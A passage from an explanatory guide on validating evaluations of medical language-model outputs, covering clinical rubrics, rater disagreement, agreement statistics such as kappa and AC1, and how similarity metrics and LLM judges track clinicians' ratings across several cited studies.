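| Raters contradict their own earlier labels | Slips, fatigue or borderline outputs | Add raters and shorten sessions |
| Raters are consistent and still differ after discussion | Different clinical standards | Keep and report both positions |

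### QUEST and PDSQI-9

An evaluator may not need to write a rubric from scratch. QUEST, the framework that Tam and colleagues built from their review, offers 17 dimensions in five groups:

- **Quality of information:** accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, usefulness
- **Understanding and reasoning:** understanding, reasoning
- **Expression style and persona:** clarity, empathy
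- **Safety and harm:** bias, harm, self-awareness, and fabrication, falsification or plagiarism
- **Trust and confidence:** trust, satisfaction

QUEST works best as a list of options and a planning guide. It recommends at least 130 outputs and six evaluators for clinical uses, although its worked example calls for at least seven evaluators. The sample sizes come from the 75th percentile of earlier studies, so they reflect what researchers have done. Whoever designs the study still has to calculate how many outputs are needed to detect a difference that matters.

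PDSQI-9 is a narrower instrument for summaries of several clinical notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a panel of nine clinicians and technical specialists adapted the instrument from an older rubric for notes written by physicians. Seven physicians trained on shared examples and then completed 779 evaluations. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

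| Attribute | What the rater judges | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Citations are present and appropriate | 0.77 |
| Accurate | No incorrect information | 0.39 |
| Thorough | Covers all pertinent patient issues | 0.42 |
| Useful | Relevant and valuable to the reader | 0.35 |
| Organized | Structure makes the clinical course clear | 0.40 |
| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | 0.15 |
| Succinct | Brief and without redundancy | 0.66 |
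| Synthesized | Reflects understanding of the patient's status and supports a care plan | 0.31 |
| Stigmatizing | Free of stigmatising language (yes/no) | not calculated |

The headline reliability of 0.867 is an ICC for the average of five raters. For one rater, the ICC is about 0.57, close to the overall alpha of 0.575. A hospital that plans to use a single reviewer should expect the lower reliability. Agreement on comprehensibility was poor partly because nearly all the summaries were clear, which left little variation for raters to agree on. The low alpha for accuracy is more worrying for a safety decision.

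The researchers also prompted models to write deliberately bad summaries to test whether the instrument can detect poor work. This probably also raises reliability, because raters agree more easily when quality varies widely. Agreement could be lower on summaries from two good products. Junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes per evaluation and seniors took 10, and their scores on 48 summaries showed no detectable difference.

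### Is disagreement error or clinical difference?

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) attribute inconsistent expert labels to bias, judgement and slips, among other causes. Differences in judgement may be legitimate, unlike slips, which are errors.

Cecil and Freedman provide strong evidence that individual annotators miss many errors. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The team then sent adjudicators 834 doubtful sections, including some that only GPT-5 had flagged. An individual first-pass annotator found only 20% or 21% of the errors in the resulting labels. Medical experts initially reported a major error in 35% of their judgements, so the errors were not all trivial.

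Majority voting makes this problem worse. If three raters each have an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, there is a 49% chance that at least one will notice it but only a 10% chance that at least two will. When errors are easy to miss, it is safer to have an adjudicator review anything that even one rater flags.

However, the 20% figure depends on the adjudicators. Some counted missing information and faulty citations as errors, which the first annotators' instructions had left out. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.05. They agreed mostly because the sections had been chosen for being suspicious and both experts usually reported an error.

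Jafari and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts can be legitimate. Their three psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written each response, had single-rater ICCs ranging from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than on ADHD. In interviews, psychiatrist A put avoiding direct harm first, B asked whether the response would keep someone seeking help, and C stressed cultural context and clear limits on the AI's role. All three positions are defensible. On boundaries, A's average score was 3.8 and C's was 2.1, so a score of 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's view.

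A hospital could still settle some of that dispute in advance. For example, it could decide that its chatbot must always identify itself as an AI, and raters could then check whether it did. Whether the rule is good for patients would remain a clinical question. Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds can't show how common each view is.

In HealthBench, physicians did not disagree more when the medical evidence was uncertain, which is weak evidence against differences in clinical judgment being the main cause of disagreement. But physicians can agree that a response should acknowledge uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently, so the finding may not apply to ratings of the treatment itself.

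A majority label suits cases where most raters are right and a few have made mistakes. When clinicians hold different standards, it hides the minority view. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises this objection about medical AI labels in general and offers soft labels as an alternative, which keep the distribution of opinions. For example, if two of three clinicians accept an output, its label could be 0.67. When a case has only two raters, as 94% of HealthBench cases do, a disagreement leaves no majority.

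The two oncologists in *OpenMTB-Audit* gave written reasons for their labels on 50 cases, and the researchers kept the disagreements without forcing a consensus. An evaluator can then score each model against each expert separately. If the same model comes first both times, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the choice of model. If the top model differs, the hospital has to decide which clinical standard it wants the model to meet.

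## Calculating agreement between scoring methods

An evaluator can use agreement statistics to measure how well an automatic score matches clinicians' labels on the validation subset, the sample of outputs that has both. The same statistics can measure how well two clinicians agree. Different statistics can give very different values for the same data because they measure different things.

### Choosing a statistic

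In the table, a "rater" can be a clinician, an LLM judge or an automatic method such as exact match.

| Statistic | What it measures | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often raters give the same label | Categories |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, given how often each rater uses each label | Two raters, categories |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with larger gaps counting for more | Two raters, ordered scale |
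| Fleiss' kappa | Agreement beyond chance, given how often all the raters together use each label | Two or more raters, categories, the same number of ratings for every output |
| Randolph's kappa | Agreement beyond an even choice among the labels | Two or more raters, categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much smaller the disagreement is than if the ratings were shuffled among the outputs | Any scale, any number of raters, missing ratings allowed |
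| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Agreement beyond chance, if raters guess only on some outputs | Two or more raters; AC1 for categories, AC2 for ordered scales |
| ICC | Share of the variation in ratings that comes from the outputs | Numeric ratings |
| Spearman and Kendall correlation | Whether two sets of scores put the outputs in the same order | Scores that can be ranked |

Percent agreement is the easiest to understand, but it can be high by chance when one label dominates. The kappas and AC1 correct for this with the same formula:

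coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coefficients equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. They differ only in how they define chance agreement. Suppose two raters label each output "accept" or "reject". They accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the outputs, and *p* is the average of the two.

- Cohen's kappa: *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)
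- Fleiss' kappa: *p*² + (1 − *p*)²
- Randolph's kappa: 1/2, or 1 divided by the number of labels if there are more than two
- AC1: 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that for yes/no labels with no missing ratings, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample adjustment. Weighted kappa has the same form as alpha but multiplies each disagreement by a weight. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

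### Perfect correlation without agreement

Correlation is a poor substitute for these coefficients because it doesn't measure whether two raters give the same scores. If an expert gives four outputs scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though the two disagree on every output.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1.00 |
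| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.71 |
| ICC for consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.77 |

The judge puts the outputs in the right order but never gives the right score. That is fine for ranking models, but if a hospital accepts outputs that score at least 4, the judge will pass two of these outputs and the expert will pass only one.

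The two ICCs differ because the consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters. The ICC also comes in single-rater and average-rater versions, so readers need to know which version a paper used to interpret a result such as "ICC = 0.80".

Correlation can also miss less regular errors. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) started with two raters' measurements that had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. When they altered the measurements so that one rater overestimated low values and underestimated high ones, the correlation rose to 0.94. They recommend a Bland–Altman plot, which shows bias at either end of the scale by plotting the difference between the two raters' values against their average.

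### One hundred outputs, two tables

Suppose exact match and an expert each judge the same 100 outputs, accepting or rejecting each one. The first column of figures is for a task where most outputs are acceptable, and the second is for a task where about half are.

| | Mostly acceptable | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Only the expert accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only exact match accepts | 2 | 2 |
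| Both reject | 3 | 43 |
| **Percent agreement** | 88% | 88% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| **Randolph's kappa** | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| **AC1** | 0.86 | 0.76 |

In the first case, exact match accepts 87 outputs and the expert accepts 95. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.833, so

kappa = (0.88 − 0.833) ÷ (1 − 0.833) = 0.28

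For AC1, the average acceptance rate is 0.91 and chance agreement is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.164, so

AC1 = (0.88 − 0.164) ÷ (1 − 0.164) = 0.86

In the balanced case, exact match accepts 47 outputs and the expert accepts 55. Chance agreement is about 0.50 under either definition, and both coefficients are 0.76.

In the prevalence effect, kappa falls and AC1 rises as one label becomes more common, even though percent agreement stays the same. Kappa's fall reflects a real difference here, although researchers often describe it as a paradox. Both cases had twelve disagreements, but exact match caught 43 of the 45 outputs that the expert rejected in the balanced case and only three of the five in the unbalanced one.

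The coefficients also change with the prevalence of bad outputs, even if the scoring method performs equally well. In the first case, exact match rejected 60% of the bad outputs and about 11% of the good ones. If those rates stayed the same but half the outputs were bad, agreement would fall to 75%, kappa would rise from 0.28 to 0.49, and AC1 would fall from 0.86 to 0.51. A coefficient from one hospital may therefore not apply at another where the model makes more mistakes, and comparing coefficients across studies is also risky.

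### Which way exact match errs

In 10 of the 12 disagreements, the expert accepted an output that exact match had rejected, and the reverse happened in the other two. If the two kinds of disagreement were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues recommend for paired yes/no results. The result is reasonable evidence that exact match is too strict on this task, probably because it rejects correct answers with unexpected wording.

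None of the coefficients can show this, because they would all stay the same if the 10 and the 2 swapped places. Exact match would then be passing 10 outputs that the expert considered unacceptable, which would be a much worse result for a medication list. The expert may also be wrong about some of the 12, so a second clinician should read them without knowing which method accepted them.

### The dispute over kappa and AC1

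The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 because he thought that kappa defines chance agreement badly. Kappa's baseline is the agreement of two raters who label every output at random, each keeping their usual acceptance rate. But a clinician who accepts 95 outputs out of 100 has usually read them and found them acceptable. Gwet instead assumes that raters are certain about some outputs and guess on the rest, choosing each label with equal probability. Nobody can observe how many outputs they guess on, so he estimates it from the balance of the labels, ranging from a lot of guessing when the split is even to very little when it is lopsided.

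*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared AC1 with kappa on diagnoses of personality disorder, and AC1 became more popular afterwards. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) argues against AC1. Vach and Gerke point out that its baseline for chance agreement, 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), is an odd choice because it is the probability that two independent raters with the same acceptance rate will disagree. The baseline also shrinks as one label becomes more common, although chance agreement becomes more likely.

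In their example, two raters each accept 90% of cases but never reject the same case. They agree on 80%, the lowest possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, the same value as in the balanced table above, where exact match rejected nearly all the bad outputs.

The problem is serious for anyone validating an automatic score, because a program that accepted every output in the first table would agree with the expert on 95 of them, more than exact match does. Its kappa would be 0, but its AC1 would be 0.95 even though it would detect none of the bad outputs.

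*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. It relies on AC1 and percent agreement to conclude that reliability was consistently strong. Kappa is always 0 when one rater never varies and the other does, so the zero isn't evidence that the annotators were careless. A high AC1 still leaves open whether both annotators could recognise the rare label.

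Papers disagree about whether kappa is reliable when one label is rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa, describing it as robust in that situation. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) uses AC1 and AC2 instead because kappa is unreliable there. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports both types of coefficient, which is safer, but it wrongly describes AC1's chance term as independent of how often raters use each label, when the formula includes those frequencies.

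Kappa is the better choice for testing whether a score can separate good outputs from bad ones, because a score that can't will get a kappa near 0. AC1 may suit other purposes, such as describing how often two careful readers reach the same verdict when nearly all outputs are good. The four counts in the table are still needed with either coefficient, because a reader can use them to calculate any of the coefficients, see the direction of the errors and work out how many bad outputs the score caught. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting percent agreement, how common each label is and at least one alternative coefficient.

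Verbal labels make the confusion worse. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists a popular set by Landis and Koch, who admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. On their scale, a kappa of 0.28 is "fair" and a value of 0.86 is "almost perfect", so agreement on the same 100 outputs could get either label. Vach and Gerke object to using these labels for AC1 because the labels were meant for kappa.

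Having many labels can also inflate agreement. If two annotators check five conditions and agree 80% of the time, adding 20 conditions that both mark absent in every patient raises their agreement to 96%. Menzner and Leidner accept that shared negatives can be informative, as on a safety checklist where every item needs checking. For a list of diagnoses, it is better to report agreement for each condition separately, with one figure for its presence and another for its absence.

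### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from 100 outputs is only an estimate. For the first table, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are:

- percent agreement: 80% to 93%
- kappa: 0.00 to 0.57
- AC1: 0.77 to 0.94

Kappa's interval is wide because its value depends heavily on the few outputs that both methods reject. If both methods had accepted one of those three outputs, kappa would have dropped from 0.28 to 0.20, while AC1 would have stayed at 0.86. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less between samples than several versions of kappa. This stability is an advantage, but a narrow interval around AC1 doesn't mean the sample contains enough bad outputs to test the score.

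The evaluator can deliberately add bad outputs to the sample to estimate the catch rate more precisely. But this also changes the prevalence of bad outputs, so the resulting kappa and AC1 no longer describe agreement on the model's normal outputs.

The bootstrap is a general way to calculate a confidence interval. The evaluator draws 100 outputs at random from the 100 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. If the sample contains several outputs about the same patient, the evaluator should draw patients instead of outputs, because errors on one patient tend to occur together. The bootstrap is particularly useful for Fleiss' kappa. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the usual variance formula, which SPSS and other packages have used, is not valid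 for confidence intervals.

### Agreement on outputs and agreement on models

The statistics above compare scores for individual outputs. An evaluator can also average each model's scores and check whether two methods rank the models in the same order. This system-level agreement can be high even when item-level agreement is poor, because random errors cancel out in an average.

A score can be accurate enough to choose between two models but too inaccurate to screen their individual outputs. Suppose that 90% of model A's outputs and 80% of model B's are acceptable, and that the score misclassifies a random 30% of outputs. It would pass 66% of A's outputs and 62% of B's. With 2,000 outputs from each model, it would rank A above B more than 99% of the time. However, 63% of the B outputs it rejected would be acceptable.

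This only works if the errors are equally common for both models. If B words its answers like the references and A doesn't, exact match will favour B however many outputs it scores.

System-level correlations also rest on very few data points. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on rare-disease cases. Four language models judged reports from six sources: published human authors, three general-purpose models and two versions of the new system. Across the six average scores, the Gemini and Claude judges have a Pearson correlation of 0.99, but a Spearman correlation of 0.54 and a Kendall correlation of 0.47. Both judges scored the stronger version of MedCaseAgent well above the other sources and the weaker version far below them, and those two points produce nearly all of the Pearson correlation. The judges disagreed about the order of the other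 four sources, whose averages were within two points of each other, so the 0.99 is little help in choosing among those four.

### Experts as the comparison value

An automatic score is unlikely to agree with experts much better than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts is the natural benchmark. But both kinds of agreement must be measured the same way. If evaluators compare the automatic score with the experts' average, which is less noisy than one expert's ratings, but compare the experts with each other individually, the automatic score has an advantage, as with MedHELM's jury.

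The size of this advantage can be estimated. If any two experts correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, another equally good expert should correlate with the average of *m* experts at about

*r* × √(*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*))

With *r* = 0.40, this gives 0.48 for an average of two experts and 0.55 for an average of five, so the additional expert appears to be better than the others but is not.

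Figures from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) show why this matters. The study examined chatbot replies to people in distress, and two clinically trained annotators and two LLM judges rated 60 of them for three behaviours: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation ("reframe"), and agreeing with the user's own interpretation of events ("endorse"). The figures are weighted kappas, except those in the third column, which are approximate because they come from the formula.

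| Behaviour | Two experts | Expected for a third expert against their average | Qwen against the average | Claude against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

On "reframe", Qwen seems to do slightly better than the experts until the benchmark is corrected. On "endorse", both judges still have higher agreement than the experts after the correction. But the confidence interval for the experts' agreement of 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true value could be nearly as high as the judges'. Chi and colleagues explain the effect of averaging and warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the annotators.

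With three or more experts, an evaluator can avoid the formula by leaving out each expert in turn, averaging the others' scores, and comparing both the automatic score and the omitted expert's score with that average. With only two experts, comparing the automatic score with each expert's score separately is simpler.

### Dropping the disputed outputs: POET

*POET* (Das, Kero and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to suggest eligibility criteria for clinical trials, the rules about which patients can take part. Two clinicians rated 200 suggestions from 0 to 3 for similarity to the real criteria. The paper then compared the clinicians' scores with those of an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, using only the 145 suggestions on which the clinicians agreed. The judge's score matched theirs on 112 of these, or 77%.

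This is slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 145 out of 200, or 72.5%, but it leaves out the 55 suggestions on which the clinicians disagreed. The judge could have matched at most one of the two clinicians on each of those, so its average agreement with a single clinician over all 200 must have been between 56% and 70%, below the clinicians' 72.5%.

Removing disputed outputs is defensible if the aim is to test a judge on clear cases, but the result then applies only to clear cases. In real use, the judge would also have to score the disputed 27.5%.

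Das and colleagues also report 88.3% agreement after merging the scores into two groups, 0–1 and 2–3. A judge that gives 2 to a suggestion the clinicians scored 3 then counts as agreeing, but one that gives 1 to a suggestion they scored 2 still doesn't. In this study, the judge tended to be stricter than the clinicians, so its average score would probably be too low.

### A two-point tolerance and 30 passes: MedCaseAgent

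Chu and colleagues checked their LLM judge against five clinical experts, who each reviewed six of ten hospital cases, giving 30 assessments. For factuality, coherence, omission and citation accuracy, they counted the judge and the expert as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a ten-point scale. By this rule, the judge and experts agreed on 23 to 26 of the 30 assessments.

Two people who chose scores from 1 to 10 at random would be within two points of each other 44% of the time. If both used only scores from 6 to 9, as raters of mostly good reports might, the figure would be 88%. A count of near matches is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how spread out the scores were.

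The study also gives weighted kappas of 0.69 to 0.76 and ICCs of 0.69 to 0.77, which are better evidence because they account for the spread. The judge seems to assess omission best when measured by matches within two points (26 of 30), but omission had the lowest weighted kappa. All these figures come from only ten cases, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for repeated cases and raters or give intervals that account for them.

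For hallucinations, the judge and the experts both passed all 30 reports, so they agreed 100% of the time. Kappa is undefined here because chance agreement is also 100%, and the formula divides 0 by 0. Kappa was also undefined for two pairs of reviewers in the literature review *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, because each pair excluded every article in its batch.

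AC1 would be a perfect 1.00 for the hallucination ratings, but it would also be 1.00 for a judge that passed everything without reading it. The 30 passes cover only ten cases, so they are weak evidence that hallucinations were uncommon and no evidence that the judge can recognise one. To test that, the evaluator could plant invented findings in some of the reports and count how many the judge and the clinicians each catch.

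## How similarity scores compare with clinicians' judgements

Several research teams have scored the same outputs with similarity measures and with clinically trained raters. The measures and raters usually agree only weakly on single answers. They often agree better on the average scores of whole systems, although a metric can still rank the worst system first. The choice of reference answer can matter as much as the choice of metric.

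### Single answers

In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 25 common patient questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases in which the lymphatic system develops abnormally. Three specialists rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed closely (ICC 0.85 for a single rater). GPT-4's answers had the highest average rating, 4.77, so the team used them as references and scored the other 150 answers against them.

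| Measure | Spearman correlation with the physicians' average | Pairs of answers in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.24 | about 58% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | about 61% |
| BLEU | 0.36 | about 62% |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | about 64% |
| Six LLM judges, given the reference | 0.51 to 0.76 | about 68% to 78% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes roughly normal scores and ignores ties. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly, and even BERTScore would put more than a third in the wrong order. GPT-4, using its own answers as the reference, agreed most closely with clinicians. Without a reference it still reached 0.66 or 0.69 (the paper gives both figures), so using its own answers explains little of its lead over BERTScore.

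An earlier study found weaker agreement. In 2024, Croxford and colleagues had GPT-3.5 propose diagnoses from 186 hospital progress notes, then compared ten metrics with ratings of the 768 diagnoses by physicians and other medical professionals. None of the metrics aligned well with the ratings. The SapBERT score did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for ROUGE-L. Two metrics that used medically trained models had negative correlations of −0.17 and −0.18. SapBERT's lead gives some support for building medical vocabulary into a metric, but no metric was significantly better than ROUGE-L. The published confidence interval for SapBERT's Spearman correlation, 0.180 to 0.189, is far too narrow for 186 notes. The interval for its Pearson correlation, 0.03 to 0.31, is more realistic.

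The task may explain part of this result. GPT-3.5 had to suggest possible diagnoses, but the reference was the list of problems in the doctor's plan. The raters scored plausibility and specificity, so a sensible diagnosis that was missing from the plan could earn credit from them and still lower the similarity score.

Correlations also tend to be weak when nearly all the outputs are good. Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues, in *Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, had two radiologists count the errors in 47 generated X-ray reports. One radiologist found at most one error in 40 reports, and the other in 44, so there was little variation for the metrics to predict. But reports with few or no errors received very different scores on BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE-L, probably because a correct report can be worded in many ways.

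### Rankings of whole systems

*Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* compares rankings of systems instead of scores for single answers. In a 2025 competition, 28 systems used excerpts from hospital notes to answer 100 questions from patients about hospital stays, in fewer than 75 words per answer. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on three qualities. The table shows how closely the students agreed with each other and which similarity measure ranked the systems most similarly to the students. SARI is a word-overlap score designed for simplified text.

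| Quality | Fleiss' kappa between students | Closest similarity measure | Kendall's tau with the students' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 0.35 | BERTScore against a clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Uses evidence from the note | 0.22 | SARI against the note | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Uses general medical knowledge | 0.16 | BERTScore against a clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 |

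The ranges come from two ways of combining the students' ratings. A tau of 0.56 means BERTScore put 78% of pairs of systems in the same order as the students. The study reports that automatic scores matched individual ratings less well, but gives no figures.

The students often disagreed about individual answers, but their rankings were stable. For the first quality, a ranking based on one rating per answer matched the ranking based on all three ratings with a tau of 0.96. Some of that match is automatic because the single rating is one of the three, but averaging over 100 answers also cancels much of the noise in the ratings, as it does for a metric's scores.

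In the rare-disease study, the physicians' ratings of one model's answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but the models' true averages probably differed by only about 0.3. With these figures, if a metric correlates with ratings of single answers at 0.40 and its errors are random, its averages would correlate with the physicians' averages at about 0.77 when each model answers 100 questions, and at about 0.96 with 1,000. It would still put 37% of pairs of single answers in the wrong order. *CHI* (2026), a study of hallucination scores for general summaries, also distinguishes metrics that suit model selection from those that can flag individual outputs.

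Zhao and colleagues say that the metrics' rankings of the models did not match the physicians', but their published averages suggest partial agreement. Kendall's tau with the physicians' ranking is about 0.2 for METEOR, 0.4 for BLEU, 0.55 for ROUGE-L and 0.6 for BERTScore. ROUGE-L and BERTScore therefore did about as well as BERTScore did in the hospitalization study, although with only six models these correlations could be due to chance. All four metrics ranked Gemma 2 last, while the physicians ranked it fourth, almost level with Llama 3.2. For short medical answers in Arabic, *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation across models of 0.72 for BERTScore and 0.98 for an LLM judge.

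### When averaging does not help

Averaging can't remove an error that a metric makes on all of one model's answers. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* provides an example. Its benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 questions for which ten medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning. Experts then scored twelve models' explanations by the share of the necessary steps each explanation contained.

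| Automatic score | Pearson correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| Five text-similarity measures | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| LLM judge without the experts' steps | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| LLM judge with the experts' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |

These correlations are for individual explanations, but BERTScore's averages for each model were no better. Med42-70B had the highest average, 0.63, although the experts rated it lowest of the twelve models. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B had the lowest, 0.55, but the judge that had the experts' steps ranked it second. Style is a possible cause, because a model that always lays out its reasoning differently from the experts will get lower similarity scores on every question.

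Part of the judge's advantage comes from counting the same steps that the experts had written. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can apply an expert's checklist, but weaker evidence that it can assess reasoning by itself. Human assessment took about 62 hours on average, compared with about five hours for the judge and nine minutes for all the similarity measures together.

Similarity scores can also be too close together to separate strong systems from weak ones. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a challenge with 4,978 questions at the level of a general practitioner. The challenge used exact match for true/false and multiple-choice questions, F1 for lists, and a blend of three cosine similarities for open questions. The table shows three of the leaderboard's 25 entries.

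| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Explain why an answer is wrong | Answer in several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The larger Llama model got more than twice as many multiple-choice questions right as the smaller one, but its similarity scores were only 0.04 to 0.06 higher. The formula compresses the scale a little by subtracting 0.25 from the raw similarity, because unrelated sentences score about that much. A perfect answer therefore gets 0.75, so a later rule that raises scores of at least 0.95 to 1 can never apply.

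The organisers found that their automatic scores did not separate the best open answers from mediocre ones. They therefore paid medical students to rank answers from six leading models and one competitor, with the reference answer shuffled in. Including the reference is a good idea because it tests whether raters prefer it to the models' answers. But Colelough and colleagues don't report the rankings, and without them there is little to support their conclusion that embedding similarity follows clinical accuracy much better than word overlap does.

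### A high cosine and a middling rating

Some studies report similarity as if it were a measure of quality. Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, worked with 100 notes that record what patients want if they become seriously ill. Nurses extracted four kinds of information from each note, and so did the model Mistral 24.07. The team then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of annotations using BioBERT embeddings:

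- code status, meaning which life-sustaining treatments the patient wants: 0.81
- completed documents, such as an advance directive: 0.78
- the patient's priorities: 0.77
- the person who would decide on the patient's behalf: 0.61

A hospital physician also rated the annotations for 20 of the notes on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The model's annotations averaged 3 and the nurses' averaged 4.

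Ekbote and colleagues describe the similarity as high but give no baseline, such as the similarity between each output and another patient's annotation. In *Correlation Is Not Enough*, texts from different domains had an average similarity of 0.76 with BioBERT. Three of the four scores are barely above that average for unrelated texts and the fourth is below it, although the baseline for short annotations may be different.

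Cosine similarity was also the wrong method for code status. The field has only a few possible values, so exact match after normalisation would show how many patients were given the wrong one. An average similarity of 0.81 could mean that every answer was correct but worded a little differently, or that some patients who had refused resuscitation were listed as wanting it.

The physician's ratings are also weak evidence, because they come from one person and 20 notes and aren't broken down by category. The study doesn't report whether the physician rated the annotations with low similarity poorly. It therefore shows only that annotations with a cosine similarity near 0.8 can have a middling rating, not how well cosine similarity tracks quality.

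### Comparing by task and reference

The table sets out the results by task and by the kind of reference.

| Task | Reference | Level | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease questions | GPT-4's answers | Single answers | Spearman 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Diagnoses from progress notes | Doctor's plan | Single outputs | Spearman −0.18 to 0.19 |
| Medical reasoning | Experts' reasoning steps | Single explanations | Pearson −0.17 to 0.45 |
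| Hospitalization questions, rated on answering the question | Clinicians' answers | Systems | Kendall 0.52 to 0.56 for BERTScore |
| The same questions and ratings | Sentences from the note | Systems | Kendall −0.39 to −0.38 for BLEU |

No metric matched clinicians' judgements best on every dataset. BERTScore did better than ROUGE-L on the rare-disease questions and on the patients' questions that Bedi and colleagues used to validate MedHELM's jury, but worse on their small sample of clinical notes.

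The last two rows show how much the choice of reference matters. BLEU's correlation was negative because the answers with the lowest ratings tended to repeat the note without addressing what the patient had asked. When the students rated use of evidence instead, BLEU against the note correlated positively with their ratings (0.31 to 0.44), since repeating the note is a way of using it. An evaluator who wants to measure both qualities therefore needs two references. Writing them is manageable. The clinicians wrote 100 answers, while the students had to make 8,400 judgements on each quality.

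As with MIMIC-RRS, a clinician's text may contain information that the model never received. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports that most facts in physicians' discharge summaries had no identifiable support in the model's input. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how well its summaries reproduced the unsupported facts, but at only 0.10 with how well they reproduced the supported ones. For a medical model, the figures were 0.42 and 0.21. A summary could therefore score higher on ROUGE by including statements that its input did not support.

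Two good expert answers may also have little in common. *MORQA* (2025), which covers medical questions in English and Chinese and includes 16,041 expert judgements, used automatic metrics to compare reference answers with each other. The answers showed limited agreement, and GPT-4o's outputs often scored higher than the experts' answers. In English, LLM judges generally agreed with the experts more closely than older metrics did, but BERTScore remained competitive on some of the Chinese data.

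When a model writes the reference answers, similarity scores may favour models that write like it. Zhao and colleagues removed GPT-4's answers from the comparison after choosing them as references. In ClinIQLink, Llama 3.3 70B helped generate the questions and answers and finished first, scoring 0.541 against the runner-up's 0.530. Medical students checked the facts, but that would not remove any advantage from similar wording.

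### What each pattern of disagreement indicates

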